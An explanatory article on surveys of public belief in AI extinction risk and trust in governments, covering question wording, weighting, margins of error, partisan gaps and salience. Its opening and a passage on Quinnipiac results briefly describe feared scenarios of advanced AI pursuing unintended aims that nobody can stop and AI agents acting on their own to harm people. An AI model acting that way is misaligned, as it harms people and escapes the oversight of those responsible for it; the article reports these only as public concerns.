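# Public trust in governments to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously: what surveys show and what shapes it

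## How surveys can measure trust in governments over extinction risk

Pollsters have asked many times, mostly in the United States and Britain, whether people think artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity and whether they trust their government to regulate it. They have hardly ever asked whether people trust their government to take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Separate totals for fear of AI and trust in government do not show how many people have both, only one, or neither.

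Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. People who worry about it are mostly thinking of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems that exist or are expected, rather than everyday AI products. One worry is that these systems will pursue aims their developers never intended and nobody will be able to stop them. Another is that people will use them to make something like an engineered plague. Pollsters often use softer phrases, such as a threat to "human survival" or to "humanity's future", and respondents can sincerely say yes to these while thinking of mass unemployment or the collapse of democracy.

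### The statement of May 2023

The phrase "risk of extinction from AI" reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with many signatories. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion, because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

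In April 2023, shortly before the statement was published, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat. The statement gave pollsters a fixed text, with famous backers, that they could put to the public word for word. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, did so within days and estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In the same poll, 68% said that in their daily lives they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

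The CAIS statement is flawed as a survey question because it combines a belief (AI could kill everyone) with a ranking (this belongs with nuclear war). Rethink Priorities later asked people who disagreed with it for their reasons. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while others thought that different problems mattered more. The statement also doesn't mention governments, so someone can agree that extinction risk should be a global priority and still be sure that nobody in office will make it one.

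### Four kinds of question

Most of the relevant polling falls under four headings.

Surveys can first measure belief in the risk or concern about it, but the results are very sensitive to wording. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The two polls took place about four months apart and may differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from asking whether people are concerned about extinction rather than whether they think it likely. Results also depend on which summary figure is reported when surveys ask for a probability. When Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by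 2100, the estimated mean was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%.

Some surveys measure trust in government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* covers confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. *Appendix B* from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, contains an older American questionnaire in which people rated their confidence in the federal government to manage AI "in the best interests of the public"; about 27% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence. Both questions are about AI in general, so respondents may be thinking of deepfakes or self-driving cars rather than extinction.

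An adequacy judgement is a view on whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount so far. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults, 65% chose "too little". The last measure is support for particular rules, such as the independent safety standards for AI companies that 86% backed in the Quinnipiac poll.

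One person can hold seemingly conflicting views on AI risk, government and regulation. Carol, a hypothetical respondent, is very concerned that AI could cause human extinction and has no confidence in the federal government to regulate it. Asked whether the government has done too little, she answers "about the right amount", because she expects further federal action to make matters worse. But she also supports independent safety standards, which would mean more regulation, because she assumes that someone other than the federal government would do the checking. None of these answers shows whether she trusts the government to take extinction risk seriously. She may think officials are very worried about it but not competent to deal with it.

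Trust has at least two parts, willingness and competence, and most trust questions don't separate them. A question about whether governments take a risk seriously is mainly about willingness.

### The nearest thing to the combined question

No published poll appears to ask people directly whether they trust their government to take extinction risk from AI seriously. The closest is an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered American voters. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 57% said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough, or seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Reuters's own summary, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), also refers to "the risks of AI" without specifying which ones.

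This question is about taking AI's threats seriously, but it isn't limited to extinction. In the same poll 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, so many of the 57% who faulted the government may have had jobs in mind. On a separate question about catastrophe, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll. Since 57 and 62 add up to 119, at least 19% of voters must hold both views, and at most 57% can. Cross-tabulating the individual answers would give the exact overlap. Even that would not show how many voters think the government neglects extinction risk, because a voter can fear a loss of control over AI but fault the administration only over data centres.

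A question that names the Trump administration also measures what people think of Donald Trump. The similar figure for Congress suggests that opinions of Trump don't fully explain the answers, though partisanship may affect answers about Congress too.

Other polls measure related opinions, but not trust in governments over extinction risk itself. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but the survey doesn't link the two findings. CBS News found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure AI "is used appropriately", a phrase that could cover almost any concern about AI.

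YouGov found in 2023 that 64% of Britons wanted the government to develop contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. A separate YouGov study found that 68% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Because the studies had different respondents, their answers can't be cross-tabulated to show how many people held both views.

The GovAI questionnaire came close to measuring this years before the statement. It included an item on failures of critical AI systems that some worry "could cause 10 percent or more of all humans to die", and the item on confidence in the federal government. But to keep the survey short, the researchers showed each of their 2,000 respondents only five of thirteen AI problems and five of thirteen institutions. If the two sets were drawn independently, about 300 people saw both items, which is a small sample for drawing conclusions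 about people who are both worried and distrustful.

Public trust in governments to take AI extinction risk seriously has to be inferred from polls that each measure part of it. How reliable the inference is depends on how good the polls are.

### Who answers, and what they answer to

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as a list of postal addresses. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so a statistician can estimate how far chance alone might have thrown off the result. The Annenberg survey uses an online panel of this type. The result can still be biased, because many of the people selected decline to take part and may differ from those who accept.

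Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, an opt-in panel made up of volunteers, and paid each person £0.60 for about four minutes. It advertised only "a survey about current attitudes" to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with a special interest in AI. It dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, leaving 2,407 of the 2,503 respondents.

Either kind of sample will have too many of some people and too few of others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose women are 51% of adults but 60% of a sample. Each woman then counts as 51/60, or 0.85 of a person, and each man as 49/40, or about 1.23. Rethink Priorities used a related but more elaborate method, multilevel regression and poststratification. The analyst uses the sample to estimate how answers vary with traits such as age, education, party and state, then predicts the answers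 for each combination of traits and averages the predictions according to each group's share of the population.

All these methods correct only for measured traits. If people who join paid survey panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and party, the methods won't remove the resulting bias. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this limitation but suggests that an online poll's inability to reach people who don't use the internet makes little difference. About 7% of American adults never used the internet in 2021, and even if all of them rejected the 2023 statement, agreement would fall only from 59% to about 55%.

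Question wording can also distort results, because many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them (agreement bias, or acquiescence). In the GovAI survey, 84% agreed that AI requires careful management, and 82% of a different random group agreed with the same statement about robots. A statement that hardly anyone rejects is a poor measure of the public's priorities. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI surveys from around the world in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. They report that question designs are so inconsistent that results are hard to compare, and that small changes in terminology can produce vastly different answers.

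Sponsors matter because they usually choose the questions and which answers to publicise. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of American voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. YouGov conducted the poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risks. Dreksler and colleagues cite what appears to be the same 82% as the share who *agreed* that executives cannot be trusted to regulate themselves, which is the question format most open to agreement bias. Sponsored figures can still be accurate, and some sponsors take precautions. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the pollsters made most policy questions a forced choice between each option and its strongest objection, and asked several of them in more than one framing. The institute also published the full wording. A result that holds up under these conditions is more credible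 than one based only on agreement with a statement.

### How large a difference has to be

The margin of error covers one kind of error only, the luck of the draw. For a percentage from a probability sample, at the usual 95% confidence, it is

1.96 × √(design effect × p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of respondents and p the share who gave the answer. Pollsters normally set p at one half, which makes p × (1 − p) equal to 0.25, its largest possible value. The design effect is the price of weighting and of other departures from a simple random draw: when some people count for more than others, the sample has less information in it than its size suggests. In the example with the women the price is trivial, a design effect of about 1.03. Real surveys adjust for many traits at once and pay more.

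Annenberg interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, with a design effect of 1.68. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(1.68 × 0.25 / 1330) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Without the design effect, it would have been 2.7 points. The sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both polls have error. If two separate surveys of this size and design each have a margin of 3.5 points, the margin for the change between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points. It is smaller than 7 because both polls are unlikely to miss by 3.5 points in opposite directions. A shift of less than about 5 points, such as from 50% to 54%, could therefore easily be chance, and a newspaper that announces "growing distrust" after a rise of 3 points has very little evidence for it.

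Margins of error are larger for parts of a sample, so differences must also be larger to be statistically significant. Annenberg surveyed roughly 660 people in each of two rounds, with a margin of about 5 points per round, so a change between February and March would have to exceed 7 points to be significant. The margin for its 115 independents is about 12 points, assuming the same design effect.

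Surveys can easily detect large shifts if the wording stays the same. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Chance would hardly ever produce a 19-point rise, even in groups of only a few hundred people. Concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%, which is not a detectable change.

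## How many people think AI could end humanity

Most Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Far fewer say it is likely to wipe everyone out. That share ranges from about a quarter to a half, depending on the pollster and the question wording.

The table below compares six American polls from 2025 and 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the Politico figures, from an online poll that the London company Public First ran for the news site. YouGov (2025) published the June 2025 result, from a question it has asked Americans since 2023. The other four are a joint poll by Yahoo and YouGov, the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, Jain's poll for the magazine The Argument, and the Quinnipiac University Poll, a national poll of adults that the university's pollsters designed with its schools of computing and business.

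| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 16% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
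| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Registered voters | Worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% worried |
| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

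Sampling error can't explain a spread this wide. Politico's stated margin is 2.2 points, which is what the standard formula gives for 2,064 people without adjusting for weighting. The true margin is probably larger, but not by enough to explain the spread.

### Why the answers range from 27% to 73%

Quinnipiac's 73% is the highest total in the table, and its question was the easiest to agree with. Respondents had only to be somewhat concerned that future systems *could potentially* threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% could say yes, as could someone who expects humanity to survive the threat. YouGov asks about concern that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. Even among liberals, only 61% were concerned about this in September 2026, 12 points below Quinnipiac's national figure from the same month.

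Undecided people account for a small part of that difference. In Quinnipiac's poll, 98% of respondents said they were either concerned or unconcerned. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the possibility that "a technology" will end the human race, without naming AI. It found 41% concerned and 45% not, leaving 14% who took neither side. If those people had split the same way as everyone else, 48% (41/86) would have been concerned, still 25 points below Quinnipiac's figure.

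Asking people whether they are concerned about something doesn't automatically produce a higher number than asking whether they think it is likely, so this difference in questions may not explain the rest of the spread. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For an "act of God", 62% called it likely and only 42% were concerned.

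Deadlines and answer scales seem to matter more. Later that month Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years, and within 50. The options included "slightly likely" as well as "moderately likely", so people who were only faintly worried had an answer that fit. An estimated 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 9% within 10. The most common answer was "not at all likely". YouGov had set no deadline, so its 44% may include people who were thinking centuries ahead.

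The word "risk" is also open to interpretation. The three answers in the Politico poll add up to 63%, which the news reports rounded to two-thirds, but 26 points came from people who chose "moderate". A moderate risk of extinction could mean 5% or 50%. Someone who puts the chance at 15%, the median answer to Rethink Priorities' question about 2100, could call the risk moderate and still think extinction unlikely. Counting only "almost certain" and "significant" lowers the Politico figure to 37%, which is much closer to Jain's 27%.

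The gap between Jain's 27% and Yahoo's 53% is harder to explain, because both are shares of people who called the outcome likely. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", since humanity might count as destroyed if machines ruled it. Jain also polled registered voters, which leaves out many of the young adults who worry most about AI. Neither difference looks big enough to explain a 26-point gap, so anyone who quotes one figure should probably quote the other too.

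Some of the difference between the polls may come from their timing. Jain finished polling on 3 June 2026. Politico and Quinnipiac published their results in the second half of September, after prominent people in the AI industry had publicly warned about the dangers. Measuring how much those warnings raised the figures would require an earlier poll with the same wording.

Respondents also differ on whether they are more worried about people misusing AI or AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, which act without a person directing each step. Respondents had to choose one, but people can have both fears, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Still, some of Quinnipiac's 73% must be thinking about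 terrorists or hostile governments with powerful tools, and they may want something quite different from their own government than people who fear that nobody will be able to switch AI off.

A survey question can be worded so mildly that the answers tell us little about whether people expect extinction. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause "significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards". People who expect proper safeguards could agree with this even if they think AI will do no harm.

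### What a concerned respondent believes

Rethink Priorities objected that the phrase "how concerned are you" in YouGov's question can mean several things. A respondent might report how likely they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture.

People can be very concerned about human extinction from AI without thinking it likely, or think it likely without being very concerned. For example, if Dan thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that AI will kill everyone, he may still say he is very concerned, because "everyone" includes his children. Priya may put the chance at one in three but say she is not very concerned, because there is nothing she can do about it. A newspaper that treats concern as belief would count Dan as a believer and Priya as a sceptic.

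In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 scenarios, from biased algorithms to the collapse of civilisation, once for likelihood and once for impact. Both groups thought existential risks were considerably less likely than economic or ethical ones, but considerably more damaging. Voters thought existential risks were more likely than the experts did. Severity accounts for much of the concern people report about such risks, so a question about concern should overstate how many people expect them to happen.

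That makes the near-tie of April 2023 rather odd. In that survey, 44% thought the outcome likely and 46% were concerned about it, but the gap should have been larger if severity were increasing concern. Many respondents may never have considered the matter and may have given both questions the same general answer, something like "AI worries me". If so, the likelihood figure is no better a measure of belief than the concern figure. YouGov may also have affected the result by asking the concern question only of people who had not called the outcome impossible, about 90% of the sample.

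Embarrassment could distort answers in either direction, since some people fear sounding unhinged and others fear sounding naive. Rethink Priorities looked for this by asking people to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have held this belief but not wanted to admit it, though Rethink Priorities notes that people may just as well have overestimated how worried others were.

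Mixing probability with severity can be acceptable if the aim is to learn what people want from their government. People can reasonably want more done about an unlikely catastrophe than about a likely nuisance, and a concern question captures some of that. Dan has good reason to care whether officials take extinction seriously, even if the chance is one in a thousand. But Quinnipiac's 73% can't be quoted as the share of Americans who believe that AI will probably end humanity.

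### AI beside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

A figure like 46% looks less striking beside people's answers about other threats. In YouGov's April 2023 poll of 1,000 citizens, AI ranked fifth by concern and seventh by likelihood among nine possible causes of human extinction. Two other polls made people choose between causes. Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely one, and in August 2025 YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three.

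| Threat | Concerned, each threat rated separately (YouGov, April 2023) | Single most likely cause (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) | Among up to three most likely causes (YouGov, August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 66% | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 8% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | second place | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 4% | 16% |
| Asteroid | 37% | third place | 22% |

AI drops from 46% to 4% because the columns measure different things. Respondents could say they were concerned about as many threats as they liked, but they could choose only one as the top threat. A person who thinks nuclear war has a 10% chance of ending humanity, and AI a 9% chance, will choose nuclear war. The 4% means that hardly anyone in the spring of 2023 put AI at the top, but it does not mean that the other 96% dismissed the risk.

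The rating format leads some people to say they are concerned about a threat without giving it much thought. In the same YouGov poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats. When people could choose only three threats, in August 2025, 2% chose aliens and 3% a zombie apocalypse. AI's 16% was about a third of its earlier 46%, while aliens kept less than a tenth of their 25%. The comparison is rough because the polls were more than two years apart and used different lists, but it suggests that concern about AI is more than automatic agreement.

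Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. Early in the April 2023 poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. A few questions later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons has reason to fear extinction in general. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more probable than the general event that includes it. The same effect may raise the level of concern in every poll in this section that names AI as the cause.

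People have consistently ranked nuclear war, climate change and pandemics above AI as threats to humanity. The 2023 statement on extinction risk placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the American public rated AI below both, at least up to August 2025. AI may have moved up the ranking since the warnings of September 2026.

### Concern since 2023

YouGov's repeated question about "the end of the human race on Earth" is the best guide to how concern has changed. Concern started at 46% in YouGov's April survey, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023).

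Critics on social media suspected that the earlier questions in that survey had frightened people. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another quoted an open letter on the "profound risks to society and humanity" from AI. In response, YouGov ran the poll of 1,000 citizens a few days later. It dropped the question on intelligence, moved the one on the letter to after the extinction questions, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Concern was again 46%, so question order had little or no effect on this question, which is reassuring for the rest of the series.

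By November 2023, concern had fallen to 43% in a YouGov survey of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the lowest reading, 36%, from around the end of November 2024. YouGov then recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

The fall of 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be chance. The recovery in the spring of 2025 is less certain. The rise was 6 points, and the margin of error for the change is about 5.7 points if both polls had the 4-point margin that YouGov gives for June. In these polls, fear of extinction was high in the first months after ChatGPT became famous, faded while AI systems kept improving, and then apparently came back, contrary to the common impression that it has climbed steadily.

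Familiarity with AI doesn't appear to reduce concern that it could end humanity. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about this, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Age may explain part of this pattern, since young people tend to use AI more, and adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 and over (60% to 30%). Concern about nuclear weapons hardly varied with age, so younger adults aren't more fearful about everything.

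### The gap between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, worry about extinction from AI differed little by political leaning, with conservatives only 3 percentage points more likely than liberals to express concern on YouGov's question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

Republicans still appeared slightly more worried in August 2025, when 18% of them and 12% of Democrats put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. This 6-point gap is weak evidence that Republicans are more worried, because its margin of error is about 7 points with the weighting that YouGov reports. Democrats also had fewer choices left for AI, since 56% of them chose climate change as one of their three, compared with 12% of Republicans.

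By early 2026 the parties had moved apart, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that a technology would end the human race. Several polls showed a clear gap in September. On YouGov's question, the conservative figure had earlier been slightly higher than the liberal one, but the liberal figure had since risen 19 points to 61%, while the conservative figure stayed at 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their rise alone would lift the national figure by nearly 5 points.

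The size of the partisan gap depends on which risks a poll asks about and how strong an answer it counts. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much larger gap, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious". That question covers AI risks of every kind, and the figures include only people who gave a strong answer. Together, the polls suggest that most people on both sides see some danger and that Democrats feel it more strongly.

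The polls don't show why liberals' views changed. Donald Trump has played down fears about AI, according to The Express Tribune, and this may have made the subject more attractive to his opponents. Liberals may also have come to dislike AI companies for reasons unrelated to extinction. The change makes it harder to connect fear of extinction with distrust of government, because the Americans who worry most about AI ending humanity now lean towards the party out of the White House. They would probably distrust this administration even if AI did not exist.

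### Britain

British and American levels of concern look similar when the questions are worded similarly. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of adults in the United Kingdom were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, while 20% were not very or not at all concerned. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans concerned, using an equally loose question. Fewer people were very concerned in the United Kingdom (29%) than in the United States (38%), but the American poll came nine months later, after the September warnings, so the gap may reflect timing as much as country.

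Britain also has the longer polling record. Since 2016 YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and in the first year only 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) describes a sudden jump after six years of tracking, in a year when ChatGPT and the extinction statement were widely covered in the news. In September 2026, after another week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported another rise in worry, this time about AI's effects in general.

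That month YouGov also asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). This wording avoids the ambiguity of "concerned" and makes clear that everyone dies, but "realistic" can mean anything from conceivable to probable.

The figures in this section are all American or British, and they are no substitute for surveys in countries such as China, Germany or Brazil, where people hear different things about AI from politicians and the news media. Translating the question may also change the results, which already differ a lot in English between "could threaten" and "will end".

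## Whether people treat the risk as a political priority

Hardly any American voters name AI as a top political issue, and those who think it will probably cause human extinction are barely more likely to name it than other voters. Politicians who do little about extinction risk may therefore be ignoring the public's fears or following its priorities. In an April 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, 93% included inflation and the cost of living among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the November midterm elections, and 6% included AI or data centres (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

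### How pollsters measure priority

Salience is how much attention a person or the public gives an issue. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people which issue is most important. If the question is open, people answer in their own words and the pollster sorts the answers into categories. If it is closed, they choose from a list, and the result depends on which issues are listed and how many they can pick. Some polls ask people to rate each issue separately, so they don't have to choose between issues.

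Researchers can also measure attention to the risk by counting news stories about AI and extinction, or by asking people how much they have heard about the subject. This attention can rise without any change in political priorities, because people can follow a story closely and still not expect politicians to act on it.

Gallup (2026) asks Americans an open question every month about "the most important problem facing this country", and hardly anyone mentioned AI in the first seven months of the year. The closest category, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April and stayed below 0.5% in the other months. In July, fewer than six of 1,200 people gave an answer in that category, while 28% named the government or poor leadership. Gallup may have counted some answers about AI in other categories, such as losing work to AI under unemployment, but unemployment and jobs also got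 only about 1%.

AI looks far more important when people can rate each issue separately. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration. About 8 in 10 gave high priority to lowering the cost of living, and 7 in 10 to ending the war with Iran. This is consistent with Gallup's result, because someone can want Congress to regulate AI and still think of several other problems first.

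Open-ended questions also produce low figures for other long-term dangers. Only 1% of Gallup's July respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change. When Britain's Office for National Statistics let people select several important issues in June 2026, 53% included climate change and the environment (ONS, 2026). Britons may care more about the climate than Americans do, but the difference in question format surely explains much of the gap.

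### Belief and priority in the same poll

Jain's poll for The Argument is a better test of whether fear of extinction becomes a political priority, because the same 3,008 registered voters answered both questions. In the poll, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. Subtracting the 25% from the 27% leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue.

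| | Named AI | Did not name AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of believers named AI (2 in 27), compared with about 5–6% of other voters (4 in 73). The poll found that about 2% of all voters were believers who named AI. If belief and priority were unrelated, that figure would be 1.6%, which is 27% of the 6% who named AI.

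Rounding makes this comparison less precise than it looks. Each published figure could be off by up to half a point, so the share who both believed and named AI could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. The rate of naming AI could then be 4% to 11% among believers and 3% to 7.5% among everyone else. Believers could be anywhere from half as likely to about three times as likely as other voters to name AI. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since 2% of the sample is only about 60 people. Even if the published figures were exact, chance alone could produce a 2-point gap between the two groups.

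About nine in ten people who believe in the risk left AI out of their top two issues. They may still care about it, since a voter who picks the cost of living and health care may well have AI in third place. The conclusion in the title of The Argument's recording, that they don't care, is therefore too strong.

About two-thirds of the voters who named AI as a top issue did not think extinction likely. Some were presumably worried about jobs or data centres, and a few may have wanted the government to help AI companies rather than restrain them. So if AI ranks higher in future polls, that won't necessarily mean more voters want action on extinction risk.

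### Why so few believers name AI

Most people put more pressing worries ahead of AI. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. In Gallup's July poll, 67% of adults thought economic conditions were getting worse.

Everyday problems come first in other countries too. In 2025 Gallup asked roughly 1,000 people in each of 107 countries about their country's biggest problem. The economy, work, governance and safety came top, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the United States was one of only nine countries where people put politics first.

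Competition from other issues can explain why only 6% of voters named AI, but not why people who believe in the risk named it about as often as everyone else. High prices make AI a lower priority for believers and sceptics alike. Believers should still name it more often, because anyone who really expects AI to kill everybody has an unusually good reason to make it one of their two choices, even if they are struggling to pay rent.

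Shallow survey answers would explain the similarity. If many of the 27% had never thought about extinction before the pollster raised it, their answers would be weak evidence of what they want from politicians. The near-tie between likelihood and concern in YouGov's April 2023 poll also fits this explanation. But the answers can't all be random, because concern has since risen among liberals and not among conservatives. Even so, people can adopt a view from their own political side without thinking hard about it.

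An unsigned blog post, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), looks at behaviour instead. It notes that people who say AI may destroy humanity still use chatbots, and that only about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The chatbot evidence is weak, because one person giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. The small march is stronger evidence, though most people never march, even about problems they plainly care about.

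Another possibility is that the danger seems too far off. Jain argues that it stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. As evidence, he notes that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but make an exception for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. He compares this to the 2022 overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only once it happened.

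The abortion example shows that an event can turn an opinion into a priority, but not that AI is off the list of top issues now because extinction seems distant. Rethink Priorities' 2023 figures are more direct evidence that many people who believe AI could cause extinction expect it to be some way off, since far fewer people called it at least moderately likely within 10 years than within 50. A pollster could test this explanation by checking whether people who expect extinction within a decade are more likely to name AI as a top issue than people who expect it later. No such comparison appears to have been published.

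There is even less evidence on whether a sense of powerlessness keeps people from making the risk a priority. Some people, like Priya in the previous section, may expect the worst but leave AI off their list of priorities because they think nobody can prevent it. None of the polls described so far measures whether people who believe in the risk think anything would help. The 4 in 10 voters who want Congress to prioritize AI laws presumably think laws can do some good, which is evidence against widespread fatalism. But most of them may be thinking about jobs or deepfakes, and people who expect extinction could be more fatalistic than the rest.

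Everyday worries and survey answers given with little thought probably explain most of the gap between believing in the risk and treating it as a political priority. Together they account for why few voters prioritize the risk and why those who believe in it differ little from other voters. The reason for the gap affects what would change people's minds. A week of alarming news may lead voters who have given the question little thought to start caring, but it may just make those who feel powerless feel worse.

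### The warnings of September 2026

A series of warnings in September 2026 came close to testing whether people treat the risk as a political priority. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately pace their progress. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, as did Elon Musk.

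SmarterArticles reports that CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios all covered Hubinger's estimate, and that Vox ran the headline "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". It also says the week "did move the numbers" in opinion polls, but the evidence is a single poll.

That was Politico's poll of 13 to 15 September. About half of respondents thought the AI leaders issuing the warnings believed their own warnings. The blog post's earlier figure, 53%, comes from the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025. The questions in the two polls differed too much for the 10-point gap between 53% and Politico's 63% to count as a rise.

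A fair comparison needs the same question asked before and after the warnings. YouGov's question about the end of the human race comes closest, but the last national reading described above was from June 2025, fifteen months before the warnings. It therefore can't show how much of the rise among liberals came in September 2026. Some of the rise probably came earlier, since the parties had already moved apart by the spring of that year.

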